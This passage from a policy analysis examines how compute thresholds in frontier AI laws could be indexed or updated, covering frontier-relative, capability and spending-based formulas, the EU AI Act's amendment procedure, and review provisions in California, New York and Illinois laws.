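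Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the US threshold of 10^26 was meant to rise over time so that it affected only a few frontier systems. The laws that now use this number don't require it to rise.

A rank would have a similar effect to a fraction but would be less sensitive to one very large training run. Epoch AI, for example, classes a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. Suppose that in the third year a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^28 operations, about five times more than expected. A threshold at a tenth of the record training compute rises to 3 × 10^27, and a rival about to release a model trained with 2 × 10^27 no longer has to comply, even though its model is as dangerous as before. Under a top-ten rule, the rival's model moves down one place and probably stays covered.

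Both versions need reliable information about the largest runs, which is becoming harder to get. In a summary from July 2026 or later, Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A threshold set at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25, half the threshold in California's law. If the record had kept growing about 5x a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for the years since 2020, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 by mid-2026 and the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26. Either growth slowed or companies stopped disclosing it, and it would be hard to tell which from a published index.

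There is some evidence that growth slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies were using a lot of compute for experiments to find better training methods before committing to large runs. It also says that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If developers keep improving their models without larger runs, a frontier-relative threshold will stay the same while the models below it become more capable.

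### A capability score

A law could also drop compute and cover any model that reaches a set score:

covered if score in year t ≥ score chosen in the base year

A threshold set at a fixed score needs no adjustment as long as the test stays the same. In the example, it covers models trained by the latest methods with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations or more. It also covers models that reach the same capability through distillation, which an efficiency index based on ordinary training would miss.

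A threshold could be indexed to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162. The margins of error matter for a legal threshold. GPT-5 Pro scores 150.3, with an interval from 148.9 to 152.5, so a threshold of 150 would leave doubt about whether the law covered it. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1, with an interval from 151.3 to 155.1, so it would be clearly covered.

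A general index may also measure the wrong abilities. A model could gain several points from better mathematics without becoming more useful to someone building a weapon, while a specialised biology model with a low overall score could be dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, for a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address. It also wants a process for updating that definition. This would be a better measure in principle, but someone would have to build and maintain the tests.

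Capability test scores also come late, and a developer may not try very hard to find a result that brings its model under the law. Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute as the first filter and capability tests as a complement. Compute would then determine who has to run the tests, and the results could determine which further duties apply. The compute threshold would still need updating, but setting it somewhat too low would do less harm, because a harmless model could be exempted after passing the tests.

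### A share of spending

A law can index the amount of safety work instead of the scope. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They were calling for a commitment from companies and funders, but a legislature could turn it into a formula:

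required safety spending = 1/3 × AI research and development budget

This formula needs no price series because the budget already reflects what compute and staff cost that year. Suppose a developer's whole research budget is three times the compute bill for its main training run, so that the required third equals the bill. For the developer of the largest model, the requirement rises from $50 million at the start of the example to about $2.3 billion three years later. For a developer that only matches the original capability, it falls from $100 million to $1.35 million. In practice, salaries would keep the second figure from falling so far, but it would probably still fall.

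The formula therefore ties safety spending to what a developer can afford. This is useful at the frontier, where a fixed sum would soon become trivial. It is much less useful for the second developer, whose model can do as much harm as the original but gets about 1% as much safety spending. A rule based on a share of spending would also need to require a minimum amount of testing.

A spending-share threshold would also need a definition of safety spending. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can both reduce accidents and improve the product, so a company could reach a one-third share partly by relabelling product work as safety. Casper and colleagues call for clear and consistent accounting standards for cost and compute thresholds, and a spending share would need similar rules for deciding which research counts as safety. Even accurate accounts would show only that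 the company had spent the money, not that the research had found anything.

SB 1047 also tied its civil penalties for the most serious violations to spending, capping them at 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for repeat violations. In the worked example, the maximum penalty for a first violation involving a model trained with 10^26 operations would fall from $10 million to $3.6 million over three years, assuming the law still covered the model.

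### The gap between the two aims

The table compares the scope thresholds after three years. The last column converts each threshold into the compute needed to reach the same capability at the start, when training methods were less efficient.

| Index | Threshold after three years | Cost of a run that size | Compute needed for the same capability at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | $36 million | 2.7 × 10^27 |
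| Consumer prices, applied to $100 million | 3 × 10^26 | $109 million | 8.1 × 10^27 |
| Compute prices, keeping the cost at $100 million | 2.7 × 10^26 | $100 million | 7.4 × 10^27 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.35 million | 10^26 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 6.25 × 10^26 | $228 million | 1.7 × 10^28 |
| Fixed capability score | About 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.35 million | 10^26 |

The threshold has to fall over time to track a constant level of capability, but rise to keep the number of regulated models roughly constant. After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of 169, and at these rates the gap grows 15-fold every year. Better data wouldn't close the gap. A legislature has to decide whether the law is for catching every model above a certain level of danger or for focusing a small regulator's attention on the newest and largest ones.

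A rule could also use two thresholds. Arnold and Bernardo suggest tiered requirements, in which some developers face fewer or weaker duties. A low threshold that follows capability could require a developer to notify the regulator and run a short set of tests. A high threshold that follows the frontier could require outside audits. In the example, models between 3.7 × 10^24 and 6.25 × 10^26 would have only the lighter duties. This is probably the most practical compromise, as long as the short tests can move a dangerous model into the upper tier.

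### Writing the formula into law

The base year fixes the relation between the threshold and the series it is indexed to. In the example, the largest run was 5 × 10^25, so a frontier-relative threshold that started at 10^26 would have to be set at twice the record. After three years the threshold would be 1.25 × 10^28, and a new model would still have to double the record before the law covered it. This problem could arise in practice, because no model on the market had passed 10^26 when the 2023 US executive order adopted it, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

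Every index also relies on old data. If the figures are a year out of date, a threshold tied to consumer prices would be only about 3% too low, but one set at a tenth of the largest run would be five times too low, and one tied to efficiency would be three times too high. Quarterly updates would reduce these errors but make planning harder. Epoch AI assumes that the largest runs last about 100 days and could eventually take nine months, so the threshold might change several times during one run. SB 1047 avoided a similar problem by using the price of compute at the start of training. A law could likewise apply the threshold in force when training starts.

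A cap on each year's change would protect developers and regulators from a bad estimate, but it could also prevent the threshold from keeping up with what it is indexed to. If no annual update could change the threshold by more than a factor of two, a threshold indexed to efficiency would fall only to 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, instead of 3.7 × 10^24. Over the same period, a frontier-relative threshold that began at 5 × 10^24 would rise to 4 × 10^25 instead of 6.25 × 10^26.

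Arnold and Bernardo suggest a different kind of limit, a clause that states the law's purpose and the boundaries of later updates. For example, the clause could confine the law to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that materially increase a named risk. This would limit the values the threshold could take, but not how quickly it could be changed.

SB 1047's rounding rule would have produced a third-year threshold of $109,272,700. That precision is harmless for a sum of money but would make little sense for training compute, since outside estimates can be off by a factor of two. A law could limit a compute threshold to steps such as 10^26, 3 × 10^26 and 10^27. The consumer-price and compute-price indexes would then produce the same threshold in the third year. Fewer developers would be unsure whether they were covered, but each change in the threshold would be larger.

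Legislators also have to decide whether the threshold can rise as well as fall. A rule that only lets it fall would delay the correction of overestimates, even though it sounds cautious. Suppose researchers report that efficiency rose sevenfold in the first year and later correct this to threefold. The threshold will have fallen from 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^25 when it should be 3.3 × 10^25. Under a one-way rule, it would stay at 1.4 × 10^25 for about nine months, until efficiency had actually risen sevenfold.

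When a threshold rises, models already in use can lose coverage. A model trained with 10^26 operations is covered in the first year of a frontier-relative rule and falls below the threshold in the second, while people may still be using it. The law could keep every model covered once it has qualified, but then the number of covered models would keep growing even if the number of new ones each year stayed steady. Arnold and Bernardo mention exemptions for models that have fallen out of use or have shown no material contribution to a specified risk after months of deployment, which would let a regulator remove old models from coverage individually.

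Finally, a series can stop or change its method. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 report on moving the Epoch Capabilities Index to a new statistical model, with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A law that required a score of 150 would have to specify the version of the index. Public agencies publish official consumer price indexes, but most of the AI series come from research groups with no legal duty to continue them.

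If an index stops being published and the law keeps its last value, the threshold becomes fixed and starts to go out of date again. SB 1047's fallback to its original compute thresholds avoided a gap in coverage but put no pressure on anyone to act. A stronger rule would name a replacement series in advance, or require a particular body to set a new number within, say, six months.

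## Who can change the EU's compute threshold, and has it been changed?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council (the governments of the member states) objects. As of December 2026, it does not seem to have done so. France, Germany and an industry group have asked for a higher threshold, and a study written for the Commission recommended 10^26.

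### Above and below the threshold

One of the two ways a general-purpose model can fall under the Act's systemic-risk rules is to have "high impact capabilities", according to the text of Article 51 on ai-act-law.eu. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. Developers of models under the systemic-risk rules must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy.

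A developer can contest the presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, and it can include arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that these arguments must concern the model's capabilities. This is difficult for a developer that notifies before training, because it has no test results yet. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the developer could compare its model's design with existing models.

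The Commission can also apply the systemic-risk rules to a model below the threshold by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must first decide, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

Much of the dispute over the threshold is about who has the burden of proof. If a model is above the threshold, its developer has to show that it is an exception. The Commission can include a model below the threshold, but it has to notice the model and justify including it. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would take on this work for every model between 10^25 and 10^26.

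### A duty without a deadline

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a measure that lets the Commission change non-essential parts of a law. The Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. Dropping training compute altogether would probably require an ordinary amendment to the Act instead.

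Article 51(3) creates a duty but lets the Commission judge when it applies, and it sets no deadline. By contrast, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act adopted in July 2026, gives the Commission until August 2, 2027 to adopt certain delegated acts on overlaps with product-safety law, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy.

The article also leaves some doubt about whether the threshold should rise or fall. It gives two examples of relevant developments: algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to supervise only a few developers.

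The phrase "state of the art" and the definition of high-impact capabilities both seem to support raising the threshold, since the most advanced models keep getting better. A European Commission Q&A likewise links systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", but it also includes other models with an equivalent impact. The best reading is probably that the threshold should keep pace with the most advanced models and that designation should cover dangerous models that are less advanced.

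### How a delegated act takes effect

Article 97 sets out the procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI* reproduces the article as amended in July 2026. The Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state before adopting an act, but it doesn't need their agreement. This stage has no time limit.

Suppose the Commission adopts an act on March 1 that raises the threshold to 10^26. It must notify Parliament and the Council at once, and they have three months, until June 1, to object. Either can extend the period by three months, to September 1. Either can block the act by objecting, but neither can use this procedure to set a different number. If both tell the Commission early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner.

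The procedure is quick for EU legislation but slow compared with AI development. Erben and colleagues use a growth rate of four to five times a year for training compute, so the compute used in the largest training run could roughly double during a six-month objection period. Article 97 has no separate emergency procedure, so the fastest course after an unexpected breakthrough would be for Parliament and the Council both to clear the act early.

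The Commission holds this power for five years from August 1, 2024. It must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, by about November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Either can revoke the power at any time, but a threshold already changed under it would stay in force.

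### The general reviews

Article 112 requires the Commission to review several parts of the Act on fixed dates. The table follows the text in the European Commission's *Article 112*.

| Deadline | Subject of the review |
|---|---|
| Every year while the delegated power lasts | List of high-risk uses; list of prohibited practices |
| August 2, 2028, then every four years | Categories of high-risk use; transparency duties; supervision; standards for energy-efficient models |
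| August 2, 2028 | Powers and resources of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| August 2, 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole |
| August 2, 2031 | Enforcement |

None of these entries mentions the compute threshold. The Commission could consider it in the general review due by August 2029, five years after the Act entered into force. If training compute grew fourfold each year, the largest run would use about a thousand times as much by the end of those five years. The annual review covers the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices, which probably change much more slowly than the amount of compute developers use.

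The Commission can review the threshold more often. A European Commission (2025) FAQ lists it among the parts of the Act that can change, but mentions a mandatory yearly review only for the list of high-risk uses. Someone inside the Commission therefore has to decide to start a review of the threshold, and can delay it without missing a legal deadline.

### The study's proposal

Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, as part of a collection by outside experts. The views in the study are the authors' own and do not bind the Commission. Lennart Heim, one of the four authors, also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Koessler.

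They recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raising it to 10^26 for now. They expect a threshold of 10^25 to capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They give no calculation for the range of 10 to 20, and elsewhere say that a market analysis of frontier developers should determine how many models to cover.

Under the framework, once the Commission has chosen how many models to cover, it would estimate how much the largest training runs will grow before the next review. It would then set the threshold, measured in operations, high enough to keep covering about the same number of models. The study assumes twofold growth over a six-month interval. The Commission would also have to check that it had enough staff to assess the models covered.

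Several kinds of evidence could then justify a change.

| Evidence | Response in the study |
|---|---|
| Training compute at the frontier keeps growing | Raise the threshold regularly |
| Too many models for the authority to assess | Raise it |
| Evaluations consistently find little risk in covered models | Raise it |
| Society becomes more resilient to a capability | Possibly raise it |
| Capabilities spread to models trained with less compute | Use other powers first, and lower the threshold only as a last resort |
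| Algorithmic efficiency improves faster than training compute grows | Lower it, perhaps leaving out older models by date of development |

The study suggests reviews twice a year, in which the enforcement authority would look at the number of models covered, recent gains in capability, and evidence of better algorithmic efficiency. Because training usually takes two to six months, the study also suggests that regulators publish a non-binding projected range for future thresholds, so that developers could see whether a model was likely to be covered by the time it was finished.

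Article 97 would leave little time for twice-yearly changes to the threshold. If Parliament or the Council took the full six months to examine an act resulting from a January review, the act would take effect around the time of the next review. The Commission could allow for this delay by setting the threshold for the frontier it expected a year ahead, but any error in its forecast would be larger.

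Erben and colleagues compare three ways to update the threshold. A formula that sets it relative to the frontier ignores algorithmic efficiency, and a leading developer could influence the result by choosing what to disclose. Scheduled reviews give time for consultation, but developers could plan their training runs around the dates. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could build up experience and react to a breakthrough. They mention a minimum period between changes as a possible addition, because developers would be less certain about when the threshold might change.

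They leave it to policymakers to decide whether the threshold's purpose is to learn about the newest models first or to cover every model at a given capability. They say the relation between capability and systemic risk is poorly understood. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 have intervals that run from 25 to 2,007. They also write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

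The weakest part of the study's case for a higher threshold is its assumption that training compute is growing faster than algorithmic efficiency. The study acknowledges that the measurements are very uncertain. Compute growth of 4–5x a year is faster than the common estimate of 3x for efficiency but slower than Ho and colleagues' median of about 10x. Compute growth may also have slowed since 2025. If efficiency is improving faster than compute is growing, the study's own framework points towards a lower threshold.

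Even if the assumption holds, a threshold of 10^26 would soon be out of date. If compute at the frontier grows four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold keeps up for only 17 to 20 months. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, so a threshold that had followed the frontier since then would have reached 10^26 in mid-2025. By December 2026 it would be between about 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27.

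### The dispute from 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, just before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission was preparing to update the threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the Commission would brief member states on its plan at the European AI Board's September 18 meeting. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

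Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 of the Act already had one, but it requires the developer to prove an exception, so the experts presumably wanted something easier to use. A good rebuttal process would make a low threshold more tolerable, because developers of plainly harmless models could avoid the extra duties.

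The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 left the threshold unchanged. The CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal had missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). Calls for a higher threshold therefore came on behalf of large technology companies as well as small European firms.

An internal Commission document from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026), which reports on the same document. LexisNexis adds that it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting the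 criteria in 2026.

A review does not commit the Commission to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update by April 9, even though experts and governments had urged one and observers expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the following months.

The Commission did finish the item at the top of its list, the rules for evaluating models and imposing fines. They took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). On August 2, the Commission had gained the power to investigate and fine developers. It could therefore enforce the systemic-risk duties before it had settled which models should have them.

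The threshold appears to be unchanged and is very probably still 10^25 in December 2026. The Omnibus left in place the Commission's power to amend it. On October 10, 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act* page described a new prohibition introduced by the Omnibus, and there is no sign that the Commission had announced a new compute threshold by then. An amending act sent to Parliament and the Council the next day could have taken effect before January 2027 only if both had cleared it early.

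### Should the Commission raise it?

Cost is one argument for a higher threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. At the same price per operation, 10^26 would cost $70 million, and complying with the systemic-risk duties would take a much smaller share of the developer's budget.

A higher threshold would also suit the Commission's limited staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit has 36 people. That would be more than two people per model if the unit supervised 15 models, but roughly one person for every three models if it supervised about 100, which is near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for 2028.

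But the Commission doesn't have to supervise every covered model equally. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for enforcement of the Act, argued that regulators should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission could do that without changing the threshold. Other covered developers would still have to test their models and report incidents, even if officials rarely checked. This approach answers the staffing argument better than the cost argument, since small developers would still have to pay for the tests.

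The case for keeping or lowering the threshold is that some dangerous models take little compute to train. If efficiency triples every year, a developer could now match a December 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations using about 3.7 × 10^23, so a threshold of 10^26 would be 270 times too high to cover it. Some of these models may no longer be dangerous by current standards, because defences have improved too, but the Commission would need to test them to find out.

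Lowering the threshold far enough to cover them all would bring in hundreds of models, many of them old and most of them probably harmless. Erben and colleagues would instead have the Commission designate models individually, which makes sense if it can find the right ones in time. It must also be able to justify each decision, which is harder without settled criteria.

The order of the two reforms therefore matters. If the Commission publishes workable criteria for designation first, it can raise the threshold to 10^26 and still designate a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. If it raises the threshold first, that model's developer no longer has to run the systemic-risk tests that might have revealed the danger.

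## What do US frontier AI laws review, and who can act on the result?

California, New York and Illinois each require a state agency to report every year on whether the state's frontier AI law needs changing. These provisions only let the agency recommend a new compute threshold. Unlike the European Commission, it cannot adopt one itself, so the legislature has to pass another law to change the threshold.

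All three laws apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. They place heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table is based on AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's (2026) text of the bill amending New York's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

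| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Indexation | None | None | None |
| Reviewer | Department of Technology | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, consulting the Attorney General |
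| First yearly report due | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |
| Criteria for updates | Five | None listed | None listed |
| Recommendations go to | Legislature | Governor and legislative leaders | Governor and General Assembly |

SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar thresholds for inflation, but these laws leave the $500 million revenue threshold fixed. At 3% inflation, it would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so it would gradually cover smaller companies. Falling compute prices change who reaches 10^26 much faster. A bank or retailer with $2 billion in sales could become a large frontier developer by training one model above 10^26, while an AI start-up with little revenue would have only the lighter duties for a model trained with as much compute.

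### California's annual assessment

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to assess three definitions and recommend whether and how to update them to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The law's stated aim is for "frontier model" to apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to frontier developers with ample resources.

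These aims mostly favour a higher threshold. If about 30 models exceed 10^26 operations at the start of 2027, as Epoch AI projects, it would be hard to argue that all of them are at the frontier. But if leading developers improve their models through better methods instead of larger training runs, a frontier model could need fewer than 10^26 operations, and the department would have good reason to recommend a lower threshold. The aims don't include older or smaller models that become dangerous, which the law's findings leave to future legislation.

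The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces the five criteria. The department must consider:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to work out who and what the law covers
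- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three closely match considerations that, according to Arnold and Bernardo, the draft of the California policy report had already listed. They wanted to add how well a measure tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is, and how easily it adapts. SB 53's preference for simple definitions partly covers clarity, but its criteria don't mention risk or evasion.

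The criteria therefore make a compute threshold of 10^27 easier to recommend than a capability test, because a developer knows its training compute before it has any test results. Both measures are hard for outsiders to verify.

The assessment also leaves out most of the law's other numbers. For example, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The department could presumably comment on these figures, but it has no duty to review them.

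A more immediate problem is how to count compute when one company modifies another's model. SB 53 counts the original training run as well as any fine-tuning the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which uses the open-weight model Qwen. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, and the law counted the compute Qwen's maker had used, Airbnb might qualify as a frontier developer. If the law didn't count that compute, a company could deploy a model near the frontier with little oversight.

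This problem will grow as more open-weight models pass 10^26 operations and more companies adapt them. Lawfare suggests counting the cumulative compute but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer. It also overstates the Department of Technology's power by saying the department can update the definition.

The department accepted public input through an online form until June 1, 2026, and said it would hold information sessions. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks reports owed to the legislature, showed no completed assessment on August 7, 2026. There is no sign that the department had published one by December, but the first isn't due until January 1, 2027.

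Even a prompt recommendation would take time to become law. SB 53 took almost nine months from its introduction in January 2025 to the governor's signature in September. At the same pace, a bill introduced in January 2027 would be signed 16 months after the department stopped taking public input. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it would grow more than eightfold over that time. The department can use newer evidence in its report, but it can't shorten the legislative process.

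An earlier version of SB 53 would have avoided some of this delay because it let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of this power among several changes to address opponents' concerns. Legislators replaced the power with recommendations from the Department of Technology.

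They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. An earlier California Assembly analysis says a committee had added the $100 million test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The fivefold increase had little to do with changes in AI costs, so even a carefully reasoned recommendation could change a lot before it becomes law.

### What New York removed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version she signed covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and it also covered distilled models. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They removed the cost floor and the distillation clause.

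The main reason seems to have been consistency with California, whose definition had neither provision. Mondaq quotes Hochul's aim of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The amending bill replaced the original article with one that defines frontier models and developers in almost the same words as California's SB 53.

Removing the cost floor made the law less sensitive to the price of compute. The amended law still covers new models that the floor would have exempted as compute became cheaper. If a run of 10^26 operations cost $100 million at the start and the price of compute fell by a factor of 1.4 each year, those models would, after three years, be the ones trained with between 10^26 and about 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

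Removing the distillation clause weakened protection. Suppose a developer uses a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to teach a smaller one that needs only 5 × 10^24. The original law could have covered the smaller model if it was similarly capable. The amended law counts the compute used to modify an existing model, but it probably doesn't count the larger model's compute toward a separate model trained on its answers. As distillation improves, increasingly capable models can fall outside the law.

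The $500 million revenue test also changes which companies have the heavier duties. A laboratory that spends $300 million of investors' money on a training run but sells very little must publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents. It doesn't have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk until its revenue passes $500 million. The version Hochul signed used a test based on compute spending, so it was better suited to companies that build powerful models before they have many customers.

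Of the two deletions, removing the distillation clause was probably worse for safety, because it left a gap that raising or lowering the compute threshold can't neatly close. Removing the cost floor was an improvement.

New York gave its new office more power than California gave its reviewer. The office can make rules to implement the law and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that serve the law's purpose. It could perhaps require developers to disclose their training compute in a standard form. But its power to implement the law probably doesn't let it replace a number in the law itself.

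The office also has its own funding, because large frontier developers must pay its running costs. It must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which would give the legislature a rough count of the companies with the heavier duties. That count wouldn't include the smaller developers likely to come under the law as compute becomes cheaper.

### Illinois's later and broader report

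Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the first report with recommended updates is due two years later. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, so the number of covered models may grow a great deal before the first official recommendation.

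The delay is partly justified because the law's framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, and the agency will need experience with them. But the agency can count models above a compute threshold without a year of audits. A short report on the threshold in 2027, followed by a fuller review in 2029, would have been more useful.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3312, would have directed the state's technology department to review the definitions and standards and recommend updates. The Senate sent it back to a committee in May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* page. The law that passed asks only for "recommended updates to this Act, if any". Under this wording, which New York's law largely shares, the agency can recommend changes to any part of the law but need not address the threshold, whereas California's department must address all three of its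 definitions.

### Federal definitions

A bipartisan House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would add a federal definition of a frontier model that matches California's, according to the Center for Data Innovation. If Congress adopted it, California's Department of Technology would have to align its recommendations with the federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. California would then have a strong reason to keep its threshold of 10^26 operations until Congress changed the federal definition, even if the state had evidence for a different number.

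A federal executive order instead leaves the definition of covered models to the director of the National Security Agency. One official can revise a definition much faster than a legislature can, but developers may find it harder to predict the next definition, and the public may find it harder to learn the reasons for it.

The states have been more careful about letting federal rules replace their own. California and New York can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to theirs, but must withdraw that acceptance if the federal rule no longer meets this standard. Illinois goes further by letting compliance with a federal rule replace compliance with the Act itself, but only if the federal rule also requires equivalent independent audits. A weaker federal rule therefore shouldn't automatically weaken these state duties.

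### Three barriers to updating

Arnold and Bernardo, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, expect laws to lose updating provisions unless someone in the legislature defends them. They identify three barriers to these provisions. Companies worry that large or unexpected changes will disrupt their plans. Legislators worry that an agency with broad discretion will extend a law far beyond its purpose, for example by using a law about extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. State agencies may also lack the staff or knowledge to choose a better definition.

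They suggest six remedies, which the table compares with the three laws' provisions for review.

| Remedy | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause or other limit on updates | An aim for each definition | A general purpose for new reporting rules, but none for threshold updates | None for recommended updates |
| Specified data, criteria and public input | Five criteria, including public input | None for recommended updates | Consultation with the Attorney General |
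| Predictable reviews | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |
| Competent body to make updates | Existing technology department, which can only recommend | Specialist office, which can recommend changes to the thresholds | Emergency agency, which can recommend changes |
| Enough capacity, including for urgent updates | No funding in the review provision | Large developers pay the office's costs | Large developers pay a fee |
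| Notice and opportunity to comment | Online form and information sessions | None specified for the yearly report | None specified for the yearly report |

California comes closest to the process Arnold and Bernardo describe, but its reviewer, the Department of Technology, has no power to act on the result. The department already approves and oversees the state's information technology projects, which is useful experience but doesn't require much knowledge of dangerous AI capabilities. New York has done the most to build capacity for review, with a dedicated office funded by charging developers. Illinois also charges developers, but gives its agency the least guidance and the latest deadline.

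All three laws guard against overreach mainly by leaving the decision to the legislature. This is effective but slow, and it keeps the threshold predictable only for a short time. A developer knows the threshold will stay at 10^26 this year but can't tell whether the legislature will ignore next year's recommendation or adopt a much larger change.

A purpose clause could make a delegated power safer. Arnold and Bernardo suggest one that confines updates to the most advanced models or those that materially increase a named risk, and another that requires a regulator to exclude models it confidently believes pose little or no material risk. The second would help with harmless models above the threshold, but regulators would also need a way to include dangerous models below it.

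California could combine such a clause with numerical limits. For example, the legislature could let the Department of Technology set the threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 once a year, after public comment and with 90 days' notice. The department could then respond to new evidence without covering ordinary chatbots or exempting nearly every developer. The department would need more expertise than the present review requires, and the legislature would still have to approve any change outside the range.

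### Disagreement over the next definition

Policy researchers who have examined these laws agree that AI changes quickly but disagree about which parts of the law need to change with it. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to change both the threshold and the quantity it applies to. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, summarises their report as proposing to revisit thresholds every year or when major advances occur. SB 53 adopted the yearly review but has no provision for an extra one after a major advance. If a developer found a much cheaper training method in February, the department could wait until the following January to report on it.

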